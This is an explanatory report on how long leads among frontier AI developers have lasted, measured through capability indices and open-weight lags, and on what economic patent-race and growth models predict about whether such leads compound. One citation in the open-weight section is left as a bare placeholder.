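# When leads in frontier AI become self-reinforcing, and what that means for safety coordination

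## What a frontier AI lead is and how long leads have lasted

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In the United States these are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), with Meta and xAI somewhat behind. China also has many developers, and Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM) release models some months after the American ones. The lead is the distance between the first developer and the next. It can shrink as rivals copy the leader, or grow because being ahead brings more data, money, computing power and research capacity. Whether it shrinks or grows affects how hard rivals race and how cautious any one of them can be, since a developer that holds a model back for safety testing loses part of its lead.

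To train a model, a developer sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Software adjusts them over weeks or months, first to make the network predict text well and then to make it succeed at tasks such as writing working code. Running the finished model means passing a user's request through those parameters to produce an answer. The leading American developers sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some models, so anyone can download and run them. Lambert (2026) calls such models "open weights" in *Open Language Models*.

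Training models, running them and doing research all use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so a company short of compute can test fewer ideas, as well as train only smaller models and serve fewer customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

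### Capability, months and customers

The most direct way to express a lead is in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index.

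Another common measure of a lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The faster the frontier advances, the more points a lead of a given number of months represents. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, so a follower three months behind is 3.5 points behind. If progress tripled to 42 points a year, the same three months would equal 10.5 points. A smaller speedup has already happened. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a three-month lead at that pace was 1.5 points.

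The same arithmetic can be applied to task length. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to these data and puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks three times as long. Measuring a lead in months is better for estimating how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up, while measuring it in capability is better for assessing what the leader can do that its rivals cannot.

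A lead can also be commercial, measured in customers or revenue. A developer that leads on the other two measures may not lead commercially, because its prices can put customers off. Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 30% of the price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks do not justify paying for the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

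Usage figures weakly support the same conclusion. Several of the most popular language models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI calls this ranking somewhat misleading because most people who use Claude do not reach it through OpenRouter. The ranking is evidence that a follower can win price-sensitive customers, but it is a poor measure of overall market share.

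### Eroding and compounding leads

Let G be the gap between the leader and a follower. The simplest way to write down what being ahead does to a lead is

dG/dt = λG

The gap G changes at a rate proportional to its size, and λ (lambda) is that proportion per year. The gap at time t is therefore G(t) = G(0)·e^(λt).

When λ is negative, the lead is eroding, meaning that it shrinks over time unless the leader gains a new advantage. At λ = −0.14 a year, the gap halves about every five years (ln 2 / 0.14). When λ is positive, the lead is compounding, or self-reinforcing, meaning that being ahead raises the leader's rate of progress relative to its rivals'. At λ = 0.5 a year, the gap doubles about every 1.4 years. When λ is zero, the gap stays the same.

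λ also depends on whether the lead is measured in months or in capability. The capability gap is the frontier's speed multiplied by the time lag, and growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so λ in capability equals λ in months plus the growth rate of the frontier's speed. Suppose the lag in months is shrinking, with λ at −0.14 a year, while the pace of progress doubles every two years, a growth rate of about 0.35. The capability gap then grows at roughly 0.21 a year and doubles in a little over three years. Two people using different units could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same lead is growing.

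The equation is crude in other ways. A positive gap stays positive whatever the value of λ, so a follower can overtake only through a shock from outside the equation, such as a new training method that it adopts first. λ also combines everything that helps or hurts the leader, and a fuller feedback model has to separate these effects.

### Changes of first place since 2023

Overtaking has been common. The table shows the top ECI score from GPT-4 onwards, using Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, with data from 1 September 2026. The margin is how many points the new leader's first record-setting model scored above the previous best.

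| Company in first place | Model that took it | Date | Margin | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 1.1 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 200 days |
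| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | still first on 1 September |

First place changed hands nine times in a little over three years, and no company kept it for a full year, which is hard to reconcile with a strongly compounding lead. Yet only three companies held it, and OpenAI held it on about 86% of the days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI extended its longer periods in first place by releasing new models, setting three more records after o3 between April and November 2025. Individual models did not stay ahead of other companies for as long. A rival matched OpenAI's o1 after 104 days, GPT-5 after 103 and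 GPT-5.5 Pro after 47, compared with 352 for GPT-4.

Most of the margins are too small to support firm conclusions. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it displaced, covers nearly the same range. At the current pace, three points of uncertainty in either direction equal two and a half months of progress, which is as long as many of the leads in the table. Only o1-mini's jump of 6.6 points clearly exceeds this uncertainty, and it came with a new method.

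The top models remained close in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Astra was tied at 169 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166, nine points above early September's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and later that month it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees' work.

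Between Lee's comparison and late October, Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166. The scores probably changed because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia notes that this refitting can move earlier scores by a few points.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. When Astra took the overall lead, it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In November, Kan and colleagues found a similar split on a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A lead in software engineering may matter more than a lead in the average to a developer that wants AI to speed up its own research.

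### How far behind the followers are

The table above covers only rival American companies. The lag of open-weight models measures more broadly how long a capability is available only from the few companies that sell access to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open-weight release reduces it, so figures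 taken on release day show it at its smallest.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. Mozilla, using the same index, put the gap at 5 points on 1 September. Estimates of λ from these figures conflict. The rise from 7 to 8 points over seven months implies a compounding lead that doubles in three years, while the fall from 8 to 5 over the next three months implies an eroding lead with a half-life under five months. Part of the swing comes from comparing an average with a single day's gap. Part may also come from changes to the index. In October 2025, Epoch described 7 points as about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but the September 2026 version puts those two models 3 points apart.

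Open-weight models lag further behind in some fields than they do on average. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 of March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. On these scores, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, as Barry concludes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the earlier GLM-5.2 and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, on which the lag was about seven months.

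A comparison across 17 benchmarks, *PLACEHOLDER*

*How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private tests. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth about general ability, and the headline average of three to four months probably understates how far open models trail.

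The gap can even appear smallest on one test and widest on another at nearly the same time. In that comparison, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, with DeepSeek-V3, released only a few weeks before R1.

The best evidence on leads between rival countries is the lag of Chinese developers, which overlaps heavily with the evidence on open weights because many of the models are the same. The next table lists five Chinese models that each set a national record on the ECI and shows how many days earlier an American model first scored at least as high, again using Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

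| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 420 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

No single λ fits this series, because the lag collapsed, reopened to more than seven months and then narrowed again. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads in AI do not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a report published in 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1, when the Chinese lag was at its shortest. The conclusion that a lead of years is unlikely still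 stands, but the trend Abiri relied on did not continue. In early 2026 Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, suggested that the gap might be widening (quoted by Epoch AI), but by July the lag on the ECI was shorter than it had been in December.

A national lead can also belong to only a few companies. On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scored above the best models of Meta and xAI and a fraction above Google DeepMind's, so only OpenAI and Anthropic then held America's lead over China. China was ahead in open-weight models. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

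### Unreleased models and worn-out tests

These are all release dates, which developers choose. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations that apply for access. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, beat GPT-5.5 by 165 to 162 on the cybersecurity index in April 2026 but never appeared among Epoch's record-holders. The strongest models inside the leading companies are ahead of anything on sale. A company that holds models back therefore has a longer lead than its public releases show, and nobody outside can say how much longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If so, rivals appear to catch up partly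 because the leader delays its releases.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once several score near the maximum. Mantell and Stewart give the example of the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, the best models win over 90% of their runs and appear similarly capable. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models tested win almost none. An index that relies on easy tests will therefore understate a lead in new abilities.

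A steady lag, even if measured perfectly, could have several causes. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little. A fixed delay in copying would also keep the lag steady, since a follower that needs four months to reproduce each advance stays four months behind however fast the leader moves. The lag could also stay steady if the leader's advantage compounds but diffusion, the spread of its knowledge to rivals, happens to cancel the growth. These explanations lead to different predictions. If compute is the cause, the lag should lengthen as the new American data centres open. If the copying delay is the cause, the lag should stay the same until leaders stop selling access to their best models or stop publishing their methods. If two strong forces are cancelling out, a modest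 change in either, such as AI systems taking over more of the leader's research, could make the lead grow after years of little change.

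## When leaders pull away and when followers overtake in economic models

Economists have asked since the 1960s whether a company that is ahead tends to stay ahead. Most of their models describe patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to succeed gets a patent. AI developers are not racing for patents in this way, but the models are still useful because they separate the reasons a leader might invest more than its rivals, which would make λ positive, from the reasons it might invest less. Nearly all of the models concern rival companies, but one, about leaders that stay too long with an old technology, concerns rival countries.

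### What the incumbent stands to lose

Suppose that one company, the incumbent, has a market to itself and expects to earn 100 from it. The incumbent and a new company both want to patent a competing product. If the new company gets the patent, the two will share the market and earn 40 each, so the new company would spend up to 40 to win it. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins the patent and 40 if it loses, so it would spend up to 60. It therefore outspends the new company and keeps its monopoly. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this model in 1982, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains it.

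The incumbent wins because a monopoly earns more (100) than two competitors earn together (80). Economists call this the efficiency effect. The incumbent doesn't have to use the patent, only keep it from the entrant. If the two products suited different customers, however, the two companies might earn 55 each. The incumbent would then spend up to 45 for the patent and the entrant up to 55, so the entrant would win.

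The result changes again when the new technology makes the old one worthless. Suppose the new technology earns its sole owner 150. An entrant with no existing profits gains the full 150. An incumbent that faces no threat of entry gains only 50, because it gives up the 100 it was already earning. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. Gilbert calls an invention drastic if its owner can charge a full monopoly price without worrying about competition from the old technology.

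The two effects differ in what the incumbent expects to happen if it does nothing. Let q be the probability that a rival invents the new technology when the incumbent does not. The incumbent's gain from a drastic invention is then

150 − 100(1 − q) = 50 + 100q

When q is 0.2, the incumbent's gain is 70, less than half of the entrant's 150. When q is 0.9, the gain is 140, and the replacement effect has almost disappeared. A low q also weakens the efficiency effect in the first example. The incumbent in that example gains 60q from holding the patent, which exceeds the entrant's 40 only when q is above two thirds, so an incumbent that thinks entry is unlikely has little reason to pay to prevent it.

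Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, added this uncertainty to the model and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so usually loses. In the drastic case, each company's current spending alone sets its chance of success per month. Let W be the value of winning and V the value of still being in the race. A company that succeeds gains W − V, so it raises its spending until an extra dollar would add no more than a dollar of expected gain. W is the same for both companies, but V is higher for the incumbent because it keeps earning its old profits until one of them succeeds. The incumbent therefore gains less from success and spends less on it.

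Reinganum extended the model in 1985 to a series of inventions, each of which makes the previous one worthless. The leader spends less than each challenger, and the lead changes hands often. With three companies, the leader would win the next round less than a third of the time. The chance of OpenAI setting its three further records after o3 would then have been below 1 in 27, though picking out one good run makes it look more surprising than it is. Most of those records were also small improvements, which the model does not cover. Gilbert points out that when an invention leaves the old technology competitive, the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as an entrant, even if success is uncertain.

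Gilbert and Newbery replied to Reinganum that the results differed because of which company moves first, not because of uncertainty. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) reviewed the exchange and concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when each company makes one decision at the start. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) had raised a different objection, that an entrant that is better at research wins the race if companies can sell patents. In the example above, the entrant could then sell the patent to the incumbent for between 40 and 60, and both would be better off than if they competed. The incumbent would keep its monopoly but would no longer make the inventions.

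Arrow's argument concerns cheaper ways of making the same product, but a new AI model is largely a new product. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than an entrant to invent a new product, because it can sell the old and new products together. Suppose the incumbent in the example could earn 190 by selling the new product to demanding customers and the old one to everyone else. That is 90 more than it would earn without inventing, whereas an entrant competing with the old product might earn only 80.

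Having more than one incumbent also affects whether an entrant is kept out. Suppose three companies earn 30 each and would earn 20 each if a fourth entered. Keeping the fourth out is worth 10 to each of them, or 30 in total, but the entrant would spend up to 20 to get in. No incumbent will outspend it alone, because two thirds of the benefit would go to the others. Vickers shows that a joint venture can solve this problem, but that the incumbents gain from forming one only when the patent is not a major improvement.

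### How price competition decides who invests more

Both Vickers and later work by Jan Boone, which Gilbert describes, find that fierce competition between products favours the leader, while weak competition favours the follower. A numerical example shows why.

Suppose a leader and a follower compete for an invention that would give the leader a wide lead or the follower a narrow one. Under fierce competition, a company earns 20 with a wide lead and 10 with a narrow one, and the company behind earns nothing. The leader then has 20 at stake and the follower has 10, so the leader invests more. Under weaker competition, the company ahead might earn 60 and the company behind 10 when the lead is wide, and 50 and 30 when it is narrow. The leader now has 30 at stake (60 minus 30) and the follower has 40 (50 minus 10), so the follower invests more.

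In both cases, the leader's stake minus the follower's equals the companies' joint profit with a wide lead minus their joint profit with a narrow one. This difference is 20 − 10 = 10 under fierce competition and 70 − 80 = −10 under weaker competition. The same rule holds in Gilbert and Newbery's model, where joint profit is 100 if the incumbent wins and 80 if the entrant does.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, modelled two companies that compete indefinitely and can change their effort as the gap between them changes. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction increases joint profits minus the joint cost of effort. If the two companies earn most in total when one is far ahead, the leader usually works harder and the lead grows. Effort costs can counteract this, because the competition may drift towards a gap that lets both companies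 relax. In some simulations, self-sustaining expectations about effort lead the follower to work harder than the leader, even though every other effect favours the leader.

### When a small lead ends the race

The models with a single round of spending leave out how companies react to each other during a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) includes these reactions. In its simplest model, two companies do research, and one starts slightly earlier. Both pay the same amount each month, and each company's chance of success depends on how long it has been at work. A company alone in the race would make a profit, but if both stayed in until the end, both would expect a loss.

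The later company drops out at once, however small the head start. If both kept going, the earlier company would be the first to gain enough experience that staying in would be profitable even against a rival. It would certainly not quit after that, so the later company would have to, and would lose whatever it had spent. The later company can foresee this, so it does not compete. This holds even if it would have had an almost even chance of making the discovery first, because it has no way of becoming the favourite.

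Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model so that companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a company can stop, take one step towards the invention, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it chooses without seeing its rival's choice for that period. If both finish in the same period, the company with more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

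Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would take two and tie, spending 20 for an expected prize of 50. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower could not tie and would quit, so the leader could save money by taking one. Each company therefore randomizes. The leader takes one step 40% of the time, so a follower that takes two steps expects a prize of 0.4 × 50 = 20, which equals its cost. The follower takes two steps 24% of the time and otherwise quits, so the leader expects to make 80 whether it takes one step or two. The follower therefore draws level in about 10% of such races. Earlier in a race, a follower that draws level can also go on to overtake.

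A follower two steps behind quits immediately because, even if it moved fast while the leader moved slowly, it would still be one step behind, where its expected profit is zero. How large a lead is safe depends on the delay before companies see each other's progress. If they saw it twice as often, a follower could close only half as large a gap before the leader responded. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower quit.

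Secrecy therefore keeps followers in the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whose model also includes a shared danger, treats the gap between AI developers' internal and released systems as a similar delay. Developers learn about much of their rivals' progress only on release day. A rival's three-month lead on public benchmarks is a weak reason to give up if its internal models might be months behind or months ahead.

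Overtaking also becomes possible when research has separate stages. In another version of the model, a company must make a preliminary discovery before it can start work on the patentable invention. A company that is behind in the first stage may still make that discovery first and become the favourite to win the patent.

For example, let each stage have a success rate of 0.5 a year, the patent be worth 100 and the discount rate be 10%. Research costs 26 a year in the first stage and 10 a year in the second. A company alone in the second stage has an expected value of

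(0.5 × 100 − 10) / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 66.7

If both companies are in the second stage, each has an expected value of 40 / (0.1 + 1.0), or about 36.4. While both are in the first stage, each has a 0.5 chance per year of gaining 66.7, which is worth about 33 a year and justifies spending 26. Once one finishes the first stage, the other would gain only 36.4 by finishing it too. That chance is worth about 18 a year, less than the 26 it would spend, so it quits. In this example, a company that started a year late is as likely as its rival to finish the first stage before the other does, because past work does not raise the success rate.

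OpenAI's first reasoning models resemble a preliminary discovery of this kind because they opened a new line of development and gave OpenAI an unusually clear lead. Other companies kept competing, although the economic model predicts that they would drop out, and one matched o1 within four months.

A leader may also have advantages other than being closer to the finish. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Which company can do this depends on how much each values winning, how patient each is, how efficient each is at research and how far each has to go. A company that is behind can therefore still be the one that its rival cannot drive out. In related work, they found that a competitor that only wants to stop the other from winning gains some strategic advantage from that aim. This may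 describe some national rivalries better than commercial ones, since a government may care more about denying a technology to another state than about earning money from it.

### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

Most races between AI developers have had neither a sure winner nor a follower that gives up. Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) models such races, in which spending raises the chance of progress without guaranteeing it. In the model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. In an earlier version by Vickers, which resembles a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first company to get a given number of stages ahead. Once one company takes a lead, both reduce their effort sharply but neither stops.

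A small difference in effort adds up over several stages. Suppose a company needs to be three stages ahead to win and is currently one stage ahead. If both companies are always equally likely to complete the next stage first, the company wins 67% of the time. If whichever company is ahead completes the next stage first 60% of the time, it wins 74% of the time. *Competition and Innovation* notes that a company has an extra incentive to innovate when doing so discourages others from investing.

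Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) that reach the opposite result. In these, all of a company's past spending continues to raise its chance of success. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending and still expect to succeed, while the follower has to spend more to catch up. If each addition to that stock helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader. If each addition helps more, the leader has a reason to keep building, but a follower with enough knowledge will still spend heavily to catch up.

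Whether a lead compounds depends partly on whether research has increasing or diminishing returns to experience. For AI developers this is uncertain, and it could change. A company probably learns less from its tenth training run for a reasoning model than from its second. But if its accumulated work produces AI systems that speed up research, later work could contribute more than earlier work did.

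A follower can also choose a different research path. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two companies that spend the same fixed amount and differ only in how they use it. Companies on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them does not change, while companies on different paths succeed or fail independently. The follower therefore wants to be on a different path, because copying the leader keeps it behind. The leader wants to be on the same path as the follower to protect its lead.

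Suppose the better path works 50% of the time and the other works 45% of the time. If the leader takes the better path and the follower takes the other, the gap widens with probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5% and narrows with probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5%. The follower has a real chance of catching up but falls further behind on average. This is the most interesting of the models for AI because it allows a follower to overtake with a new method while the average lead still grows. Even a dramatic case of overtaking is therefore not necessarily evidence that leads erode.

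Cabral's result applies only when the two paths are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both companies take it. One version of the result also requires the leader to be far ahead. The other two hold for a lead of any size, but only if companies care either very little or very much about future profits. Cabral also suspects that the follower would do better if it saw the leader's choice before making its own. AI developers often do see it, because they can tell from a released model that an approach works even if its maker keeps the details private.

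Imitation can narrow a gap even without a race for a new invention. In a model by Jovanovic and MacDonald, differences in technology lead companies that are behind to copy those ahead, which makes them more equal. A larger gap leaves more to copy, which gives λ a negative component. Copying alone can take a follower no further than the leader.

### Experience, and leaders that keep the old technology

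In the race models a company gets ahead by doing research. It can also get ahead by producing and selling, if its costs fall as it gains experience. Suppose the first unit a company sells costs 10 to make and each later unit costs 6. Customers buy from whichever company is cheaper. If only the leader has made its first sale, it can charge just under 10 and earn almost 4 per unit. If the follower also made a sale, both would have costs of 6, and competition would remove their profits. The follower would therefore gain nothing by catching up, while the leader would lose that profit on every later sale, so the leader cuts its price as far as necessary to keep the follower out.

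Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied a more realistic version, in which customers have different tastes and the follower wins some sales. If companies care either very little or very much about future profits, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows. In other cases, this may not hold. In this model, the leader's advantage from experience disappears once both companies have sold enough to reach the lowest possible cost.

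Experience can even work against a leader when it does not carry over to a new technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) proposed this as an explanation for why technological leadership passes from one country to another, as when Britain lost its industrial lead. In the model, a country that has long used one method is highly productive with it and pays high wages. A new method then appears that will eventually be much better but is at first less productive than the old one in experienced hands. Switching is unprofitable for the high-wage country but attractive to a low-wage country, which gains experience with the new method and overtakes the leader.

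Suppose each worker in the leading country makes 10 units a day with the old method and earns 10, so each unit costs 1. Each worker in the follower country makes 4 a day and earns 5, so each unit costs 1.25. A new method initially lets a worker in either country make 6 a day, and experience will later raise this to 20. In the leading country, a unit made the new way would cost 10 / 6, or about 1.67, so companies keep the old method. In the follower country it would cost 5 / 6, or about 0.83, which is below the leader's price, so the follower switches first. With these wages, this happens whenever the new method starts at between 5 and 10 units a day. Below 5 neither country adopts it, and above 10 both do.

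Each company in the leading country acts rationally by staying with the old method. Experience with a new one would spread to every company in the country, so none could keep the benefit of switching early and none will bear the initial loss. A large AI developer, by contrast, can sell its current model while researching a replacement and can keep much of what it learns. The record since 2023 is ambiguous. Anthropic held first place on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI overtook it with the first reasoning models, but Anthropic's lead had been narrow and recent, so it is hard to call this a case of a follower adopting a new method while the leader stayed with the old one.

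### Which conditions apply to AI

The table collects the conditions under which each model predicts lasting dominance and those under which it predicts catching up or leapfrogging.

| Condition | Favours lasting dominance | Favours catching up or leapfrogging | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the old product | Old product still competes, and entry would lower joint profits | New product makes the old one worthless | Gilbert; Reinganum |
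| Link between spending and success | Highest spender is sure to win | Success depends partly on luck | Gilbert; Reinganum |
| Competition between products | Fierce | Weak | Vickers |
| View of rivals' progress | Immediate | Delayed | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Course of research | Steady accumulation | Separate breakthroughs | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Returns to past research | Increasing | Diminishing | Doraszelski, in Gilbert |
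| Choice of research path | Follower has to take a less promising path to differ from the leader | Follower sees the leader's choice first (a conjecture) | Cabral |
| Copying | Slow or expensive | Quick and cheap | Jovanovic and MacDonald |
| Experience with the old technology | Carries over to the new one | Does not carry over, and the follower has lower costs | Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon |

AI developers fit partly into both columns. Research is uncertain, progress inside companies is partly hidden, and copying is quick, all of which help followers. Price competition may be fierce for simple tasks, where several models are good enough, and weaker for difficult ones. The economic models provide no common scale for combining these conditions, so counting the rows in each column would not show whether AI leads grow.

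The assumption of exclusive ownership probably fits frontier AI worst. In most of the race models, the first company to succeed wins the whole prize, but rivals have matched new frontier AI models within months. Gilbert notes that an invention without a patent can stay exclusive if competition would remove all profit once a second company had the same technology, because no second company would then pay to develop it. But AI developers have repeatedly paid to reproduce each other's advances. They presumably expect to earn something from coming second, which would make the prize for coming first smaller than the value of the whole market.

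Quick copying also weakens the replacement effect. If a leader expects a rival to overtake it within a few months whatever it does, q is close to one, and keeping its current model on sale unchanged preserves that model's profits only briefly. There is therefore little reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to hold back a better model to protect sales of an older one. That could change if one company gained a lead of years, because q would then fall and the leader could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

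The models in which followers quit also depend on a finish line and a market too small for two companies. Frontier AI has no agreed finish line, and several companies have kept spending while behind. The nearest equivalent would be a level of capability after which no rival could catch up. Whether such a level exists is disputed, but a developer that believed it did might behave like a company in a patent race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on patent-race models in this way and adds a risk of catastrophe that all the companies share.

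Most of the models have only two companies, while frontier AI has several. Cabral considers this limit important and compares it to the difference between a sailing race with two boats and one with many. A leader can copy one rival's moves, but not those of several rivals all trying different methods. If each of five followers has an independent 10% chance of finding a better method in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds that year. A leader can therefore be ahead of each rival on average and still often lose first place.

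Most of these models leave out differences in how much companies can spend, and this is their most important omission. In them, a leader pulls away because it has more to gain from spending on research, and either company could spend more if it chose to. But Anthropic's compute budget is many times those of some Chinese developers, and a follower cannot close a gap that large through a stronger incentive alone. Except for learning by doing, the models also leave out ways in which being ahead makes the next advance cheaper or quicker. A leader with no greater incentive than its rivals could still pull away if its existing model brought in data or revenue, or did some of the research.

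## The threshold between a shrinking lead and a growing one

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) splits λ, the growth rate of a lead, into its parts. The study, from the American research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, which could be single countries, rather than two companies. Sytsma assumes AI that can reliably do any job a person can, and looks for the conditions under which an early lead in such AI keeps growing until the follower can no longer catch up.

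### The three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, X, is the difference in how productive each unit of human or AI labour is. The deployment gap, Z, is how much more AI labour the leader has put to work. The hardware gap, H, is how much more compute the leader has. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

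dX/dt = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

The term min(Z, H) is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, and it appears because a bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The term max(Z − H, 0) is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and is zero when hardware is plentiful. Y is the income gap. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, Y equals X + Z, or X + H when hardware is the limit. If investment responds slowly, Y starts at 70% of that sum and approaches it over several years.

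| Symbol | Meaning | Range (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
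| μ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
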